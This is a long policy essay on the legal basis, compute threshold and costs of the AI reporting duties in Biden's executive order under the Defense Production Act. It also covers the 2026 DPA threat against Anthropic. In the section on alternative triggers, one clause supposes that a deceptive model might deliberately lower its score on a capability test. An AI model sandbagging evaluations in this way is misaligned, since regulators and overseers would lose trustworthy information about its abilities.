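Mehra bases her account of the act's purpose on its text and history. In the declaration of policy, Congress told defence agencies to ensure "the adequacy of productive capacity and supply", and much of the rest of the act concerns contracts, loans and purchases. Presidents used it accordingly. Truman and Eisenhower gave priority to defence orders, Ford sped up the building of the Trans-Alaska pipeline, Carter paid for research into synthetic fuels, and Trump directed General Motors to make ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. She thinks Trump went beyond the act when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open, and that Biden did too when he used it during a shortage of baby formula, because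 neither problem threatened the national defence.

In her view, the AI reports fit this history even less well. AI was not in short supply, since the industry took in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden's order. Biden was also asking for "abstract knowledge," while earlier presidents had wanted equipment and materials.

Mehra also relies on three court decisions. *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1996, is the most useful to her. President Clinton had used a very broadly worded procurement statute to bar federal contractors from permanently replacing striking workers, and the court struck his order down. Mehra takes from the case that even a broadly worded power requires a "nexus", a demonstrable connection between what the president orders and what the statute is for. It isn't enough that the order might do some good. This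 test is reasonable, but the court ruled against Clinton mainly because his order conflicted with federal labour law, and Mehra names no other statute that the AI reports would have violated.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Mehra cites it to show that judges do not simply accept a president's account of his own powers. That is true, but Truman had claimed the power from the Constitution and did not use the DPA's seizure procedure because his lawyers considered it too cumbersome. Biden relied on the DPA, so a court would have had to begin with the meaning of section 705.

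The third decision, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), concerns the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless the statute is clear. Mehra suggests that the AI reports might qualify, because they could be costly and because legislators in 45 states introduced 694 AI bills in 2024. She concedes that she has no cost figures, and says only that it is "not inconceivable" that courts would apply the doctrine to an executive order.

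Her position on executive orders has since become stronger. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Supreme Court has used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. But tariffs raise the price of imports across the whole economy, while BIS expected the reports to take all the companies combined about 5,000 hours of work a year. The reporting rules therefore seem unlikely to raise a major question, unless a court considered the importance of AI itself and not just the paperwork.

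### Where the case is weak

The main problem with Mehra's argument is her account of Biden's purposes. She presents three quotations from the order as the reasons for the reports. They concern ethical development, the labelling of AI-generated content, and harms such as fraud, bias and the displacement of workers. All three come from the order's opening sections, where Biden explained why he was acting on AI in general and set out principles for the agencies to follow. Section 4.2, which covers the reports, has its own statement of purpose. There Biden told the Commerce Secretary to collect the reports to ensure the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure.

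BIS's list in the Federal Register of what companies had to report doesn't mention jobs, labels or bias either. The closest the proposed rule comes is its definition of red-team testing, which includes "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws testers might look for. A critic could cite that phrase, but it isn't enough to support an argument that the main purpose of the reports was to address bias.

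Mehra also describes the DPA too narrowly, as a tool for supplying tangible goods in a crisis. Under the act, national defence includes stockpiling, which is preparation for a crisis that has not happened. Mehra herself quotes the act's provision on defence needs "during peacetime" and its definition of critical infrastructure, which includes cyber-based systems. According to Rozenshtein, the government regularly uses the DPA to get priority for its orders of software and IT services.

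Mehra also concedes that Biden "plausibly derived" the power from section 705 and that its wording, taken alone, would give him wide discretion. In her view, Trump could lawfully order AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. She thinks courts would probably defer to him, as the Supreme Court did in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) when it upheld his restrictions on entry from certain countries. He could even, she says, require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks. Biden's order went less far, since it required companies to report tests but not to run any. If Mehra is right, the president can use the DPA to demand safety information from AI developers. She objects to the reasons Biden gave for section 4.2 and to the breadth of its questions.

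### The government's defence

BIS had tried to supply the missing connection four months before Mehra's brief. Its proposed rule tied each group of questions to something the government might need to do for the defence industry. A count of the companies developing powerful models would show whether officials needed to stimulate development, and the answers on reliability and security would show which models were fit for defence products. Red-team results on dangerous abilities would show whether the government had to invest in defences against enemies who used such models, or ensure that developers had safeguards against theft and misuse.

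BIS also relied on a passage in the DPA about international competitiveness, arguing that American defence manufacturers would fall behind if they could not build these models into their products.

The questions about supply, reliability and security fall well within the act, because a government that buys weapons containing AI has an obvious reason to ask whether the AI works and who could tamper with it. Red-team results are harder to justify under the act, because a finding that a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon bears more on public safety than on what defence contractors can produce. The act's definition of national defence could cover such a finding under homeland security, emergency preparedness or the protection of critical infrastructure. BIS could have made a stronger argument by citing all three, but it quoted only the first sentence of the definition, which omits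 emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. The open-ended request for "other information" would have been even harder to defend if the bureau had used it to ask about matters with little connection to defence.

Bullock and other lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, also called two of the critics' public objections "legally dubious". These were that the DPA is about production and not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. The lawyers seem right, because section 4.2 did not restrict what a company could build or release, and section 705 does not require an emergency. However, they did not predict that the duties would survive in court, and they thought that a full system for licensing AI models would almost certainly need new legislation.

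### From one survey to a quarterly duty

The best precedents for the reports are industrial-base surveys, the main use BIS has made of section 705. Bullock and colleagues cite two Commerce Department assessments, one of the supply chains for information and communications technology, completed in February 2022, and one of the American AI sector from August 1994. BIS routinely used the DPA to collect information, although Thierer and Chilson had told the House hearing that they knew of no precedent for the reports.

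A typical survey asks about employment, suppliers, finances, production, research and export controls, and BIS sometimes adds a few unusual questions for the agency that wants the study. Questions about a developer's training plans would fit under research, while those about its results on self-replicating models would be among the unusual ones. Still, the survey BIS sent to AI developers on 26 January 2024 was recognisably the same kind of survey, and the clause on industry studies describes it almost word for word.

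The quarterly reports would have been a new kind of requirement. A company is done with a survey once it returns its answers, but under the proposed rule a developer would have had to keep reporting for at least as long as it trained models above the threshold. The rule would also have applied automatically to any developer that crossed the threshold, whereas BIS sent the survey only to companies it had selected. BIS put the draft rule in the same part of its regulations as its surveys, but under a heading about "special requirements for on-going reporting".

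Treating a permanent duty as an industry study, as BIS did when it called the reporting an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry", is a stretch but defensible, because a single study of a field that changes every few months soon goes out of date. The government could also have fallen back on the wider power to collect what it needs to administer the act. Section 705 lets the president act "by regulation" and require people to submit reports and keep records, which suits a standing duty at least as well as a single questionnaire. Past practice would have helped the critics, though. In *West Virginia v. EPA* the Supreme Court treated the history of an agency's power as a reason for caution, and BIS had little history of using section 705 to permanently monitor an industry's plans.

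No court ruled on these questions. Bullock and colleagues knew of no challenge to the duties as of July 2024, and Trump's later revocation of the order left nothing for a judge to decide. If a developer had sued, the government would probably have won on the survey. It would also have had the stronger argument on the quarterly reports, as long as it kept its questions closely tied to defence. This forecast is uncertain because the rules were a new use of an old statute, and the Supreme Court has been sceptical of such uses.

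### The threat against Anthropic

The DPA's main powers, including section 705, expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. They lapsed in October 2025, and in November Congress restored them until the end of September 2026.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration threatened to use the act far more coercively against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials told Amodei that the government might invoke the act or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

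Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth had in mind Title I, the part of the act that lets the president put government orders ahead of others. Title I also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein calls the move from the power Biden used to demand information to Title I "an enormous escalation". Presidents have barely used the power to allocate since the Korean War, so the courts have had little chance to define its limits.

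Whether the threat was lawful depended on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted the existing Claude without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, the government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude and remove its safeguards, the government's case would be weaker, because the act does not clearly allow it to make a company create a new product. By default, the Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question if a developer's training choices count as expression.

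Biden's order had slightly weakened Anthropic's position by making it harder to argue that the DPA did not apply to AI at all. Mehra's reading of the act would not have protected the company much either. If the DPA exists to secure supplies for national defence, an order for a model that the armed forces want to use fits that purpose better than a requirement to report red-team results.

Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ban its products across the government. As Rozenshtein noted, the DPA threat implied that Claude was essential to national defence, while the designation implied that Claude endangered it.

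Some people who favour light regulation did object. *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, condemned the threat and treated it as worse than the designation, which the magazine had already called "highly undemocratic". That October, the Cato Institute, whose Jennifer Huddleston had testified against Biden's order, published Grabow's attack on both parties' use of the DPA, although he was writing about subsidies. Democrats also objected. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that Congress had not passed the act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies".

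Rozenshtein found the administration's position ironic because Republicans had called Biden's much milder reporting duties "overreach". That is a fair criticism of the party, since its politicians had described the reporting rules as an abuse of the act, but it doesn't show that Thierer, Chilson or the Republican attorneys general approved of the threat.

### Congress and the future of the act

Phil Gramm, a former Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, once called the DPA "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". The National Taxpayers Union quoted him when it asked Congress to reconsider the act after its use on AI. On 15 April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve the DPA Modernization Act, which would revise the DPA and renew it until September 2031.

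It would do little to stop another president from demanding reports on AI. Its main new limits apply to Title I, which the president could use only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. In June, Davidson, an Ohio Republican, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). His amendment would also have cut the words "or appropriate" from the main Title I power, so that the president could use it only where "necessary". These changes would have given Anthropic some extra arguments in February, but they would not have guaranteed it much, because presidents declare national emergencies easily and keep them going for years. Biden used one such emergency, over malicious cyber activity, for his cloud rule.

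The House bill leaves the information power in section 705 largely as it is and raises the maximum fine for refusing to comply from $10,000 to $100,000. The only new limit the Congressional Research Service describes is a ban on using the power to obtain sensitive personal information, which has little to do with training runs or model weights. The bill would also add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would make it easier to justify asking whether a model can help someone start a pandemic. A new subcommittee on emerging technology would consider AI among other fields. As of mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Trump did not cite the DPA in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on testing powerful models.

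Congress has extended the DPA by only about ten weeks. A stopgap spending law that Trump signed in early September moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). According to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026), Congress had not passed another stopgap by 30 November, though the White House had reportedly suggested extending government funding to 31 March. Extending funding alone would not preserve section 705, so unless Congress also renews the DPA, the government will lose the power to send any company a mandatory survey under it after 11 December.

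## Is training compute a sound test of which models should report?

Even if the Defense Production Act allowed Biden to require the reports, he had to decide which developers would file them. He set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. Some critics who raised no legal objection thought training compute was the wrong measure, and their case has held up better than the legal one.

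The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) briefly argues against using training compute to decide which models should report. The centre, part of a technology think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, agreed that the government would benefit from collecting data on the AI industry. But it argued that a model trained with a great deal of compute might be harmless, while a more efficient one might be dangerous and never reach the threshold. It wanted BIS to use performance-based thresholds and update them as AI changed. It cited a single essay to support its claim that compute is a poor measure of risk.

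### What compute leaves out

Sara Hooker, who wrote the essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that develops language models (Cohere, *The Limits of Thresholds*).

Hooker complains that neither the White House, which set its threshold at 10^26, nor the European Union, which chose 10^25 for its AI Act, explained why the number should not be higher or lower. She is right about this. When BIS proposed its rule, it observed in the Federal Register that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use", but it didn't explain why models would become dangerous at that level.

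She also argues that the link between compute and ability is weakening. Better data, better training methods and new designs let developers build more capable models with less compute. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than a Llama 3 model with 8 billion.

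These examples compare parameters, but the order counted operations, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Training a small model can take more compute than training a large one if the developer uses enough text. None of the models in these examples is on Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. The examples show that a new small model can beat an older large one, but not that small models could match the best models of their time.

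Her point about prediction is better. Researchers have found scaling laws, formulas that relate training compute to a model's error in guessing the next piece of text. But they can't tell from a lower error which skills a model will acquire, and some skills improve erratically as models grow. So nobody in 2023 could have worked out whether models would start being able to help with bioweapons at 10^25 operations or at 10^26. This undermines any exact threshold, but it is also a reason to want reports, since a government that can't predict what the next model will do has more need to ask its developer.

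Hooker also points out that the order did not say how to count compute for a system that combines several models, or for a model that one company trains and another trains further. BIS could have settled most of this in the rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group, asked the bureau only to measure compute consistently and suggested a method from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Heim and Koessler recommend the same guidance. They add that the fine details matter little when the compute used in the largest training runs is growing so fast.

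The objection about small specialised models is harder to answer. The order had a lower threshold for biological models, but Hooker reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it sixfold and did not seem clearly riskier than earlier models. Because the lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, a developer could also keep such data just under half of the total and face the much higher general threshold. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds in general, are unsure whether they make sense in biology at all. Data quality matters more there, and specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many laboratories might have to report.

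### A crude filter for a cheap duty

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. They say compute correlates loosely with a model's error, error with ability, and ability with risk. They defend compute as an initial filter, which a regulator uses to find the few models worth a closer look before deciding from tests and risk assessments whether the developer has to do anything more. Environmental regulators in the United States similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and study the site in detail only if it does.

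A filter for deciding which models should report has to be easy to apply, and training compute meets that requirement. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Developers also can't easily game the measure by using less compute, because with the same methods that produces a worse model. By contrast, a developer may be able to get a low score on a test of dangerous abilities without making the model any less capable.

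A compute threshold also exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price for chips and excluding staff and earlier experiments, so a university laboratory or a young start-up was not going to cross the threshold by accident in 2024.

They also argue that cruder measures should carry lighter duties. This is the best answer to the Center for Data Innovation. The complaint that some models above 10^26 operations are harmless would have been a very strong objection if the order had banned them, but section 4.2 only required their developers to fill in a questionnaire. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the more serious error, because the government then learns nothing about it.

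That worry also had a fair answer in 2023 and 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in the largest models, and a threshold set just above existing models would catch them. This argument holds only if someone keeps the threshold up to date and ability continues to track training compute.

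### How fast the number ages

Researchers call the fall in the compute needed for a given level of ability "algorithmic progress", although much of it comes from better data. A 2024 estimate, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses for comparison, was that the requirement halves every eight months. Biden signed the order 37 months before December 2026, which makes about 4.6 halvings:

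10^26 ÷ 2^(37/8) ≈ 10^26 ÷ 25 ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations

On this estimate, a developer in December 2026 would need a twenty-fifth of the compute to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023. Two other estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are similar, with halving times of 6 and 7.5 months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) suggests a faster decline. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold a year. The paper combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale of ability. It then uses families of Meta's Llama models, in which every model shares the same data and methods but differs in size, to estimate how much extra compute alone improves ability. It attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods.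 The estimate is based on only three families, which gave results ranging from no decline to a fiftyfold decline a year.

Anson Ho, the lead author, reviewed the evidence again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He counts all training, including the stages after the main run, and his best guess is that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho says that the data are thin and that his guess might change from one day to the next. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute.

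| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time | Equivalent of 10^26 by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate | 2.8× | 8 months | 4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6× | 4.6 months | 4 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 8 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 12 months | 1 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 2.1 months | 6 × 10^20 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2 months | 3 × 10^20 |

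At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, the eight-month estimate cuts the cost of a $70 million training run to about $3 million. The best guess cuts it to about $60,000, and the high end to about $400. The last figure is hard to believe, which suggests that the fastest rates cannot have held for three years over so wide a range. One reason may be that gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that is right, a group with little compute benefits less than the table implies. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the same ability needs only about an eighth of the compute by December 2026.

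The threshold also left a smaller margin than it seemed to, since it was only about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. On Ho and colleagues' scale of model ability, five times the compute adds about 0.27 units, while the best models improve by 0.55 units a year from all causes combined. The gap was therefore equal to about six months of progress. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had closed that gap by October 2024, probably with well under 10^26 operations, since Anthropic put its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

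Supporters of compute thresholds had expected the thresholds to become less effective over time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) fully supports using compute where regulators need to monitor the inputs to AI, but concedes that better hardware and software will erode many such measures. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governing by compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

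The order told the Commerce Department to update the threshold, which answers the complaint that it was fixed for good, but did not say whether to raise or lower it. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, so that it still covers models of the same ability. Falling chip prices and growing budgets are a reason to raise it, since more companies can afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler describe this dilemma but do not resolve it. BIS seems to have leaned towards raising the threshold, because it told small businesses in the Federal Register that updates might limit how many more of them the rule covered. Raising it would have limited the paperwork but exempted models more capable than any the order's drafters had seen.

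### Compute spent outside the main run

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model, developers have sold reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models give better answers when they use more computing, but computing during use doesn't count towards training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that users could therefore raise a model from below the threshold to the level of those above it. The gain is limited, since a model of GPT-4's generation could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computing. But a threshold that included computing during use would depend on what each customer did with the model, which a developer can't report in advance. The essay suggests a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26 as a possible fix.

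Heim and Koessler wrote just before this change. They knew that improvements after the main training run could help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute, and they suggested setting thresholds with a roughly tenfold margin to allow for this. They did not expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

The scores that Ho and colleagues published in 2025 suggest that this was too optimistic. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini scores 2.47 at its high setting. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without this kind of reasoning, scores 2.09, and Claude Opus 4 scores 2.26. Yet Epoch AI thinks o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 operations to train, against estimates of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Opus 4. The estimate for Opus 4 is speculative, and the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which favours reasoning models.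 Still, the model with the least training compute scored highest by a wide margin, which supports the Center for Data Innovation's point. GPT-5, which scores higher still, also used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, though GPT-6 probably won't, according to the article's title.

Much of a reasoning model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. BIS's definition of training was broad enough to cover this stage. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, partly because the later stages then used so little compute. That reason has weakened as developers have put more effort into those stages. Epoch AI notes that companies publish too little about them to establish a trend, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has weakened.

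Distillation is another way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with little compute. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. If the teacher took 10^26 operations, a student made at that ratio would take 3 × 10^24. The recitals of the EU's AI Act suggest counting the compute used to produce synthetic data. BIS defined training as a process by which a model learns, and that definition arguably excludes the compute the teacher uses to generate the student's training data.

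A company that trained its own large teacher model would have had to report it, and the government could then have asked about the students. The reporting gap is wider when a second company trains a student on the teacher's published answers, because that company might never do a training run large enough to report.

### Which models crossed 10^26?

No model released while the order was in force is known to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. The first model above that threshold in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations and rates this among its more precise estimates. OpenAI's o1 is the main doubtful case from before the revocation, since Epoch AI could not estimate its compute.

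The threshold still appears to have covered at least one developer, xAI. The order applied to training as well as finished models, and Epoch AI gives Grok-3 as an example of a training run that lasted about 100 days. If that is right, xAI must have begun the run by November 2024, when Biden's order still applied, and so had a run to report, although BIS had no final rule in place.

Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, which BIS cited in its proposal, projected in 2024 that the top models would pass 10^26 operations that year if compute kept growing fourfold annually. The projection was about two months too early, counting to Grok-3's release.

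By mid-2025, Epoch AI had put only two models above the threshold, Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. It had no estimate for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers now disclose so little about training that any count for late 2026 is an estimate. Epoch AI forecast about 10 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario for 2027 and 80 in its aggressive one. It expected more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a lower median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028, still far more than BIS had in mind.

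The largest training runs have grown so fast that it is plausible dozens of models now exceed the order's threshold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year. If the largest runs have kept to that pace since Grok-3, they now use close to 10^28 operations, roughly a hundred times the threshold. But companies file the reports, and thirty models might belong to eight or ten developers, which is within the range of zero to 15 companies that BIS gave in 2024.

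No model on the market exceeded the threshold while the order was in force. For a few months in 2025 the threshold separated frontier models from the rest, but ordinary large models now exceed it. Hooker was right to warn about hard-coded thresholds. Her broader claim, that compute is a poor guide to which models matter, fits 2025 much better than 2023.

### What else could trigger a report?

The obvious alternative is a test of capability, which the Center for Data Innovation preferred and which measures something much closer to danger. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so this trigger could not have produced reports on planned training. It would also have burdened developers more, since they would have had to test a model just to learn whether they had to report it. Heim and Koessler add that small changes in wording can alter a model's score, and that a company, or even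 a deceptive model, might deliberately lower the score. Tests work better as a second stage, after a simpler measure has picked out the models worth testing. The Trump administration nevertheless used a capability trigger in June 2026, when it defined covered frontier models by a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10%. This threshold would never go out of date, but the number of models it covers would depend on which ones regulators rank. Epoch AI projected between 61 and 88 notable new models for 2025, so the rule would have covered between three and nine. If the ranking included every small variant that hobbyists publish, it would cover hundreds. A developer also could not know in advance whether it had to report, because that would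 depend on what its rivals released. Tying the threshold to the largest known training run, say at a tenth of its compute, would be simpler, but it would still miss a model like o4-mini.

"Effective compute" tries to adjust training compute for better methods by estimating how much compute a model would have needed without them. Researchers can't agree on the rate of algorithmic progress to within a factor of 25, so a legal duty should not rest on effective compute. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

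A threshold in dollars has most of the advantages of a compute threshold, because companies budget for training in advance and keep accounts. As chips improve, the same sum buys more computation, about 3.3 times as many operations after three years at the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI reports. But the cost of frontier training has been growing 3.5-fold a year, so a fixed sum still falls behind the frontier. A dollar threshold also would not account for more efficient methods, which let a company get a better model for the same money. There would also be arguments over how to price chips that a company already owns.

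Company size is the worst measure of danger, since a large firm may build nothing worrying. Yet it avoids the counting problems that have most weakened the compute threshold. If the law covered every developer that spent more than a set amount on AI each year, and required it to report on its most capable models however it had trained them, those models would be covered even if they relied on reasoning, reinforcement learning or distillation. The government would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's, as it would under the order. In 2023 compute was the better choice, because a model's ability still followed it closely and a developer could calculate it in a minute. By late 2026 it is better to use size or spending to decide which companies report, and to keep training compute as one of the things they report.

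## What would reporting have cost, and which companies would have paid?

The threshold of 10^26 operations exempted any company that could not afford a training run that large. Opponents still described the reports as a burden on American developers, especially start-ups. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule, warned that "unnecessary red tape" would deter innovation, but did not estimate the cost in its announcement.

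BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That is an average of at least 333 hours per company, or about two months' work for one person. BIS did not explain how it had arrived at 5,000 hours. It could have asked the companies that answered its January survey how long their answers had taken, but it did not mention doing so in the notice.

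### What the trade groups asked for

Three trade groups thought the estimate of 333 hours was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said each report would need work from the teams that run the computers, build the models and test them, the business staff who forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who advise them all. It asked for annual reports. CCIA wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work, and wanted reports once or twice a year, with 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. SIIA (2024) also asked for reports once or twice a year and said its members' experience suggested they would take considerably longer than estimated.

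None of the organizations that thought the Bureau of Industry and Security had underestimated the reporting hours gave its own number, although the US Chamber of Commerce had surveyed its members. They were probably right that the estimate was low. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), failing to report could be punished by up to a year in prison instead of a $10,000 fine, so a company's lawyers would have checked every line of its report.

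None of the three groups asked BIS to drop the rule, and CCIA expressly supported its aim of making powerful models safe and reliable. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, reviewed the public comments and found that no leading AI company had objected to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year and have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only for standardised information relevant to national security. Bullock describes the duty as little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months, which is accurate for the quarterly notice but understates the work of answering the questionnaire that would have followed.

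The two sides disagreed less about reporting frequency than it seemed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) supported quarterly notices but said notices would be insufficient only if they were more than six months apart. CCIA, SIIA and Anthropic would all have accepted notices every six months. Each notice had to cover the following six months, so two a year would still have included every planned training run. The Chamber's annual notice would have left out plans for half the year unless BIS also required companies to report further ahead. Neither schedule would have caught runs decided on at short notice, so MIRI wanted developers to report those within about a week. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also recommended extra reports between the regular ones.

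The Chamber and CCIA also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. BIS had written in the preamble that a company with nothing new to report could send a simple notice, but the text of the rule allowed this only for companies with no reportable activities. BIS could have fixed this with one sentence, which would have spared the owners of large data centres a good deal of repeated reporting.

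### The paperwork and the training run

The cost of the reports means little until one compares it with the cost of the training that triggered them. Assume a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, runs at 40% of that speed and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 each, those hours cost about $139 million. (Heim and Koessler's more optimistic assumptions gave about $70 million.) Now price BIS's 333 hours at $200 each, to allow for senior engineers and lawyers:

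333 × $200 ≈ $67,000, or about 0.05% of the training run

Even if the trade groups were right about the hours, reporting would cost little compared with a training run. If the reports took ten times as long as BIS estimated, they would cost a company about $670,000 a year, or 0.5% of the cost of a single run. If each of those hours also cost $1,000, the share would be 2.4%. These percentages overstate the burden, because a developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, and may do several large runs in a year. The smallest reportable cluster would contain 100,000 of these chips, and renting it for 20 minutes would cost as much as the 333 hours of reporting work that BIS estimated.

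The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supported the rule, called the costs of compliance minimal compared with those of building large models. That is correct for any plausible number of hours spent on reporting. The comparison leaves out what a company would lose if its secrets leaked from the government, which is a separate and more serious objection.

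### Start-ups

BIS certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, which for this purpose have annual revenue of no more than $47 million. A single training run at the reporting threshold would cost about $139 million, roughly three times that limit. A start-up could fund such a run with investors' money before it had any revenue, and so still count as a small business, but it could then also pay for the two months of paperwork.

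Much of the evidence that start-ups would suffer was second-hand. Esube Bekele, who oversaw AI investments at In-Q-Tel, which invests for the US intelligence agencies, told a conference in December 2023 that smaller start-ups were afraid of the reporting requirement. "Would that be too much?" he asked, according to The Washington Times (2024). The newspaper did not name a start-up that expected to report. In a November 2023 news article that the Press Herald reprinted, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) said that reporting would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Le (2024), in *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, a post for a student-run law journal, argued that start-ups rarely have a compliance team, and a16z pointed out that some have no lawyer. All of this is true of small companies, but Le never mentions the threshold of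 10^26 operations, and neither Casado nor Bekele is quoted naming a small company close to it.

Ben Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that large companies had shaped the rules to keep out competitors. Regulation often favours large firms, because they can spread the cost over more business, but Section 4.2 is a poor example. It required reports from the large companies and exempted nearly all of their smaller rivals, and the large companies' own trade groups were asking for fewer reports.

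The objection is much stronger for future years. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, a run that cost $139 million in 2024 will cost about $19 million in 2029 and $2.6 million in 2034. By then, BIS's 333 hours would cost 2.6% as much as the run, and many young companies would be over the threshold. BIS could have raised the threshold to exclude them, but the order did not require it to, and MIRI told the bureau that better training methods could make it necessary to lower the threshold instead. Lowering it to 10^25 operations would have immediately cut the cost of the cheapest reportable run to $14 million.

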